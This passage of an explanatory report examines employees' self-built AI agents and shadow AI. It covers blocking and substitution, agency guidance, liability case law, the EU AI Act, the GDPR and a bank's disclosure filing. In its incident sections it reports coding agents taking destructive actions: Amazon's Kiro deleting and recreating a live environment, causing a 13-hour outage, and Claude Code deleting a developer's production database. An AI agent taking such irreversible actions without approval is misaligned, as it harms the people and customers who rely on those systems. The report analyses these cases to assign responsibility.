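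Most participants doubted that blocking could end unapproved use, because staff could switch to their own devices or photograph the screen. One participant said that after a ban "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations." These warnings were mostly predictions. The participants had no measurements of personal use from before and after a ban, and such use is hard for an employer to measure.

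Monitoring was more common than blocking. One organization's system for detecting data leaks recorded more than 1,300 events in a month, and another participant said such systems worked only "to some extent". Several organizations used their monitoring results to start a conversation with the employee or to decide which tools to buy.

Many organizations offered an approved substitute, usually Microsoft Copilot. One participant said that staff whose employer doesn't provide tools will "find a way to get the tools." Participants generally thought offering a substitute had reduced the risk, but unapproved use continued alongside it, particularly where staff found the substitute less capable or harder to get. One said that people were already using ChatGPT by the time the policies arrived and that "the inertia of that has continued."

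The study doesn't discuss how substitution affects the use of agents. An employer that gives staff paid Copilot licences to get them off ChatGPT also gives them Copilot Studio, so it may replace unapproved chatbot use, which it can partly see, with approved agents that nobody reviews.

A few organizations avoided this by switching off particular features. At least one disabled agent functions and stopped staff from bringing their own licences, but left the rest of the approved AI available. This is close to what advocates of a closed start want for agents. The study doesn't report whether employees at that organization then built agents elsewhere.

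### What government agencies advise

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, to increase an agent's access in stages, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. They also suggest that, before giving an agent a repetitive task, organizations ask whether the task could be dropped. The first leave agent would probably meet this standard, but the second, which changes personnel records, probably would not.

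The agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and denying access to any agent that isn't in it. Employees could still build whatever agents they liked, but those agents couldn't reach company data until someone registered them. This only works if someone decides whether to register each agent. Copilot Studio automatically gives new agents an identity in Entra, so a company that treated that identity as registration would let them all in.

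The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that design, buy or run agents deliberately, and they don't discuss what employees do after a refusal. The NCSC, the British agency among them, addressed that in its September post on shadow AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC expects unapproved use to persist because staff adopt new services faster than their employers can assess them. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* adds that the agency blames unapproved use on approved tools that don't meet people's needs and on unclear or overly strict policies. IT Pro presented the advice as a call for a crackdown, which describes only part of it.

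NCSC researcher Simon B wrote in *Spotlight on shadow IT* (2023) that technical controls are only part of the solution and that organizations should find out what their staff need. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* similarly says that shadow AI is often a sign of unmet need, and advises employers to make it safe for people to disclose what they use.

These recommendations fit together if a company is strict about what agents can reach and lenient with the people who build them. But they are expert judgments rather than trial results. The NCSC cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. Microsoft sells an approved alternative to such tools, and the figure doesn't show whether any particular restriction would reduce their use.

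### The missing comparison

There seems to be no controlled comparison of closed and open default settings for agents. The CSIRO researchers found that most writing on how to reduce shadow AI is prescriptive, and that few studies use data from real organizations. They also found several publications that criticize bans for leading people to hide their AI use. That claim may be true, but it has no better support than the claim that bans work.

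Microsoft reported that workflow creation rose 32% after it introduced personal environments. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement, but Microsoft never closed the builder and had no comparison group.

A large employer could run a better test without much difficulty. It could open the builder to a random half of its departments and have the other half request access, with an answer promised within two days. After six months, it could compare how many agents in each half failed one of the four tests, how many caused an incident, and how many useful ones employees built. Network and permission records would show some of the work that had moved to outside services, but the employer would need an anonymous survey to learn about agents on personal phones and private accounts.

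Until someone runs such a test, the reasonable course is to set different defaults for different agents. Private agents that only read what their maker can already see can be allowed by default, because they add little access and are easy to rebuild elsewhere. Writing to company systems, using maker credentials and sharing with the whole organization can be blocked by default, because mistakes there affect other people. Microsoft's IT department does roughly this. A smaller company will probably have most difficulty handling requests quickly, and an employee who waits three weeks for a connector has a good reason to try a personal account.

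## Who is held responsible when a self-built agent causes harm

Outsiders who lose money or privacy because of an employee's agent will normally seek compensation from the employer, whether or not anyone there approved the agent. Two rulings suggest that the employer would often lose, though neither involved a self-built agent. Responsibility inside the company is harder to divide because the agent's maker, the administrators and the vendor each made some of the decisions.

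### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused a partial refund.

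In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

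Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

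The Air Canada ruling carries little weight as precedent. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its decisions don't bind the courts. Air Canada also argued its case badly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it never submitted. Above all, the chatbot was an official one that the airline had put on its own website for customers to use.

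Still, much of the reasoning would apply to an agent that nobody approved. Suppose the purchasing clerk's agent emails a supplier that a delivery can come a month late, and the supplier reschedules its production. The supplier sees an ordinary message from the clerk's work address and can't tell that an agent wrote it, so its reliance is about as reasonable as Moffatt's. The same would be true if the clerk's private dot sent the message through the work mailbox.

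The employer's best defense would be that it couldn't have taken precautions with an agent it didn't know about. That defense is weak for the leave agent, which is in the company's own tenant, where any administrator could have looked at it. It is stronger for the insurance analyst's script. A customer harmed by the script would probably have to argue instead that the insurer is legally responsible for what the analyst did.

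### When an employer answers for an employee's acts

Under English law, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without being at fault itself. This vicarious liability applies if the wrongful act was so closely connected with what the employee was authorized to do that it can fairly count as part of the job.

The UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020) shows the limit of that connection. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at Morrisons, resented the company after a disciplinary warning. In November 2013 he was assigned to send the entire workforce's payroll data to the company's external auditors. He did so but kept a copy, which he later posted on a public file-sharing site and sent anonymously to three newspapers. He was sentenced to eight years in prison, and more than 5,500 of his colleagues sued Morrisons,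 according to the UK Supreme Court's case page.

Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but that alone did not make Morrisons liable. Nobody had authorized him to publish anything, and he was pursuing a personal vendetta instead of his employer's business.

Few people who build agents resemble Skelton. The court contrasted him with an employee who is furthering the employer's business "however misguidedly", as a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB puts it. The insurance analyst fits that description fairly well, because sorting customer complaints was the analyst's job, even though the script was a bad way of doing it. If the complaints leaked from the analyst's private account and customers sued, the insurer would probably be held liable for the analyst's carelessness.

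The insurer's ban on unapproved tools probably wouldn't protect it from liability. English courts have long distinguished rules about how to do a job from limits on what the job is. In *Rose v Plenty* (1975), a milkman let a 13-year-old boy help on his round, against his employer's express orders, and injured the boy by driving carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable because the milkman was still delivering its milk. The answer would change if the analyst had copied the complaints to build a product for sale, since that would be a private venture.

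The day after the Morrisons ruling, Thakerar (2020) and a co-author, both lawyers, similarly wrote that employers would most likely still face the consequences of an employee's data breach unless the employee was vindictive.

Vicarious liability, however, makes an employer liable only for a person's wrongdoing, and an agent isn't a person. Suppose the coordinator wrote sensible instructions for the leave agent and tested it properly, but it then entered a wrong date that cost a colleague a month's pay. The coordinator may not have been careless. The colleague would then have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps because it let anyone build agents that change personnel records and reviewed none of them. The lack of a permissions review would help prove this, though a court might want evidence that a review would have caught the fault.

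### Deployers and providers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its authority for non-private purposes. If an employee uses an agent for work, the employer is normally the deployer.

Suppose the human resources coordinator builds a third agent, which reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act's list of high-risk uses expressly includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Microsoft sold the company a general-purpose builder, and the coordinator chose to use it for recruitment. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of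 a provider. The company may be a provider anyway, because the Act also covers systems that an organization develops for its own use.

Providers of high-risk systems have much heavier duties than deployers. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and inform the people it affects. A provider also has to manage the system's risks, document its design, test its accuracy and assess whether it complies with the Act before anyone uses it. The coordinator might build the ranking agent in an afternoon without knowing about any of these duties.

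The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list that pose little risk, such as those that do a narrow preparatory task. It doesn't exempt systems that profile people, and ranking candidates on their experience and qualities almost certainly counts as profiling. An agent that only converts applications to a common file format would be more likely to qualify. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul Weiss, so the boundary may become clearer.

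The Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. It postponed them to December 2, 2027 for employment and other listed uses, National Law Review reports. The amendment left the Act's transparency duties in place, according to the law firm Cobalt, and added bans, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

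| Part of the Act | What it could mean for a self-built agent | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | No agent may infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2, 2025 |
| Transparency duties | People who chat with an agent must learn that it is AI, unless this is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| Added bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | Unlikely to affect an agent built for office work | December 2, 2026 |
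| Duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment | The employer may have a provider's duties for an agent that ranks applicants | December 2, 2027 |

The delay may have a lasting effect. Under the Act's transition rules, the new duties largely don't apply to high-risk systems that private companies already had in service before the duties begin, unless the design later changes significantly. A ranking agent from 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years. To rely on this exemption, the company would need a record of when the coordinator built the agent and what has changed since.

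### Data protection duties

The GDPR already applies to the ranking agent, so the company can't wait until December 2027 to think about it. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect people, such as automatically rejecting a job applicant. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The agent's ranking may come close to being one if a recruiter interviews the top ten applicants and never opens the other 200 applications.

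Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller for the leave agent, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. Microsoft is normally a processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf. The controller must have a legal basis for using the data, keep the data secure and be able to show that it complies. These duties apply even if the IT department doesn't know the agent exists. Leave records can reveal a pregnancy or an illness, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data.

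The controller generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That is a short time to work out what an unlisted agent had access to, especially if the agent used maker credentials, which hide who made each request.

The analyst's script sends customers' complaints to a model provider through the analyst's private account. The insurer has no contract with that provider, and data controllers are supposed to have one with anyone who processes data for them. Sending the complaints may itself be a breach, even if nobody else ever reads them.

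An employee who takes data for private purposes can also become a controller. The UK Supreme Court treated Skelton, a Morrisons employee, as one under earlier data protection law. It added that Morrisons would still have been vicariously liable if the other conditions had been met, so an employer can't escape liability simply by calling the employee the controller.

These rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them after passing the amendments to the AI Act.

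### What vendors' contracts leave to the customer

Business contracts for cloud software usually make it difficult for an employer that pays for the harm to recover the money from the vendor. The vendor commonly promises to run and secure the service, while the customer is responsible for its users, its settings and the data it puts in. Many contracts also cap the vendor's liability, often at about twelve months' fees. A company that pays $60,000 a year and loses $1 million through a misdirected agent would then recover about $60,000 at most, even if it could prove that the vendor was at fault. Contracts often make exceptions, such as for copyright claims over a model's output, but these wouldn't cover a wrongly paid salary.

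The vendor's warnings can also count against the customer. Copilot Studio's alerts before publication may not change what makers do, but after an incident Microsoft can show that it warned them. After the Power Apps exposure, Indiana's health department accepted that the misconfiguration was the state's, although Microsoft had chosen the default setting.

An employer has even less protection when an employee uses a private account, because the contract is between the employee and the vendor. If company data ends up in that account, the employer may have to ask the vendor to delete it as a favor, or threaten to sue. A bank in Pennsylvania had to do this with an AI vendor in May 2026.

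### The CB Financial filing

Community Bank learned on May 5, 2026 that someone had handled customer information with an AI application the bank had not authorized. Two days later its parent company, CB Financial Services, decided the incident was material, meaning important enough for investors to know about. US-listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and CB Financial reported this one on May 11, two business days after its decision.

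CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers among the exposed data. It does not identify the application or give the number of customers affected. The company considered the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. It expected no material effect on its finances, and the incident had not disrupted accounts or payments. A company may therefore have to publicly disclose an incident involving an employee's use of AI even if the incident costs it little.

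The filing doesn't mention an employee, but Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reports that an employee uploaded the data. By the bank's account, it contacted the vendor early enough to keep the data out of model training. If so, the bank was fortunate, because it depended on a vendor it had not chosen.

*Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for 'Shadow AI'* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, describes this filing as the first cybersecurity 8-K over shadow AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that financial institutions also face banking regulators, state laws on notifying customers, and class actions. At least one claimants' firm, CohenMalad, has invited affected customers to contact it.

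Nothing in the filing suggests that the application was an agent, and the description would also fit an upload to a chatbot. But the reporting rule concerns the exposure of data, so a self-built agent could trigger it too. The rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence". When the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2023, it said this includes a company accidentally exposing customer data and thereby allowing unauthorized access to it. A help desk agent that showed customer records to strangers would therefore probably qualify, even if the company's settings allowed the agent and its maker had broken no rule.

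### How agents lose their owners

A company trying to establish who is responsible usually starts with the agent's owner, who may no longer work there. When an employee leaves, the company closes the accounts and collects the equipment it knows about, but it can easily overlook an agent that is on no list. The agent is then orphaned, meaning that its owner has left or the owner's account is disabled.

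What happens next depends on the agent's credentials. If the leave agent uses each colleague's access, it will probably keep working after the coordinator leaves, and nobody will have a reason to ask who looks after it. An agent that uses its maker's credentials will tend to fail once IT disables the maker's account, so colleagues will at least notice. An agent with a database password or key written into it can be the most dangerous, because that credential works until somebody changes it. Until then, the agent can keep reading or changing data with nobody responsible for it, and the former employee may still know the credential.

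A change of job within the company can have much the same effect. If the coordinator moves to the finance department, the records still list a current employee with an active account, so an automatic check for orphaned agents does not flag the agent. But the coordinator no longer follows changes to the leave policy and may assume a successor has taken over the agent.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity suggests that agents often lack owners, but it doesn't show who the named owners were or whether they could change or stop the agents. The first owner is often the maker, because the agent-building tool records the maker's name automatically. The coordinator never agreed to look after the leave agent for the whole company, but anyone investigating a fault would find the coordinator's name first.

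Microsoft's internal rule that each agent have two owners reduces the risk that an agent will be left without an owner, but it also lets each owner rely on the other. The rule would help more if one of the owners managed the work the agent does, since a manager can give someone time to maintain the agent.

### Amazon's "user error"

The best-documented dispute over who was to blame for an agent's mistake concerns Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes, sells and encourages its own engineers to use. Kiro isn't a self-built agent, but the engineers decided what it could do without their approval, as people who build their own agents do.

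According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the AI agent Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025 to a system that shows customers what they spend. Four people familiar with the matter said that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that nobody had asked a second person for the usual approval of the changes.

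Amazon told the newspaper that the cause was "user error, not AI error". Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its own statement, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief, affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries.

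The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon did not say in its statement how long the interruption lasted or whether Kiro deleted the environment. The main factual dispute is about a second incident. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but a senior AWS employee had described at least two production outages.

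Whether "user error" is a fair description depends on who gave the engineer those permissions, which Amazon doesn't say. The engineer presumably chose to let Kiro work without supervision. But Amazon had let one person change a live system without a second approval, and it had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems and by training its staff. Peer review would make little sense as a remedy if the only problem had been one careless engineer.

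Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made this one. That is true, but it doesn't settle who was at fault, because the deletion required both Kiro's decision and the excessive permissions that let Kiro carry it out.

Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after its retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the document.

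Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in the AI-related incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The label "user error" covers the engineer's trust in the tool, but not the failure to update the wiki, the tool's reliance on it, or the systems' failure to contain the mistake.

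It is unclear what Amazon changed afterwards. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

### Whether blame falls on the nearest person

Amazon's engineers may have become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to it, even if that person had little control. The human absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, protecting the system and the organization behind it. Elish's main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The operators and pilots took much of the blame, though the systems' design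 also contributed to the failures.

For the claim to hold, blame must fall on the nearest person, and that person must have had little control. Some recorded cases fit the claim better than others.

| Case | Who took the blame | How much control they had | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada | The airline ran the chatbot and could have corrected it | No |
| Power Apps exposure, Indiana | The state health department | It could have changed the setting but didn't know about it | Largely, though it is an organization |
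| Kiro outage | An unnamed engineer, under the label "user error" | Chose to leave the agent unsupervised; it is unclear who set the permissions | Partly |
| Amazon retail incident | An unnamed engineer, and Amazon's own systems | Could have checked the advice, but not how far the error spread | Partly |
| Grigorev's database | The developer himself | Could have required the agent to ask first | No |
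| CB Financial | No individual in the filing; the company reported it as its own incident | An employee chose to upload the data | No |

Alexey Grigorev's case is the clearest exception. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live system for a duplicate and deleted it, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He took the blame, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", but he had also removed the checks that would have prevented the deletion.

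CB Financial's chief executive, who had signed the filing, didn't visibly take the blame either. In September the company extended the executive's contract to April 2029, according to WPXI's *CB Financial extends CEO’s contract into 2029* (2026), which does not link the extension to the incident. The filing does not disclose what happened to the employee.

These six cases suggest that Elish's claim fits companies' explanations better than the law, although cases that attracted publicity can't show how often anything happens. A claimant wants a defendant who can pay, and vicarious liability exists partly for that reason. A company explaining a failure to the public has other motives. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming an engineer also protects its product. A company that had only bought the agent might prefer to blame the vendor.

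An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues supports part of the claim. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. The Kiro outage looks like a case of two errors, so the public might be inclined to accept Amazon's explanation. But the human drivers in the experiment had made real mistakes, so the results don't show that people blame someone who had no control. Judgments about a fatal crash also may not carry over to a deleted database.

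Makers of agents also have more control than the operators in Elish's examples. The coordinator chose to give the leave agent write access to personnel records and to share it with the whole company, and can reasonably answer for both decisions. But Microsoft chose to open every connector to every maker by default, and the company's administrators accepted that default and let agents go without a second reviewer. If the agent corrupts a colleague's leave record, the company will have to correct it and pay for any loss. An internal investigation that blamed only the coordinator would leave the same settings in place for the next maker.
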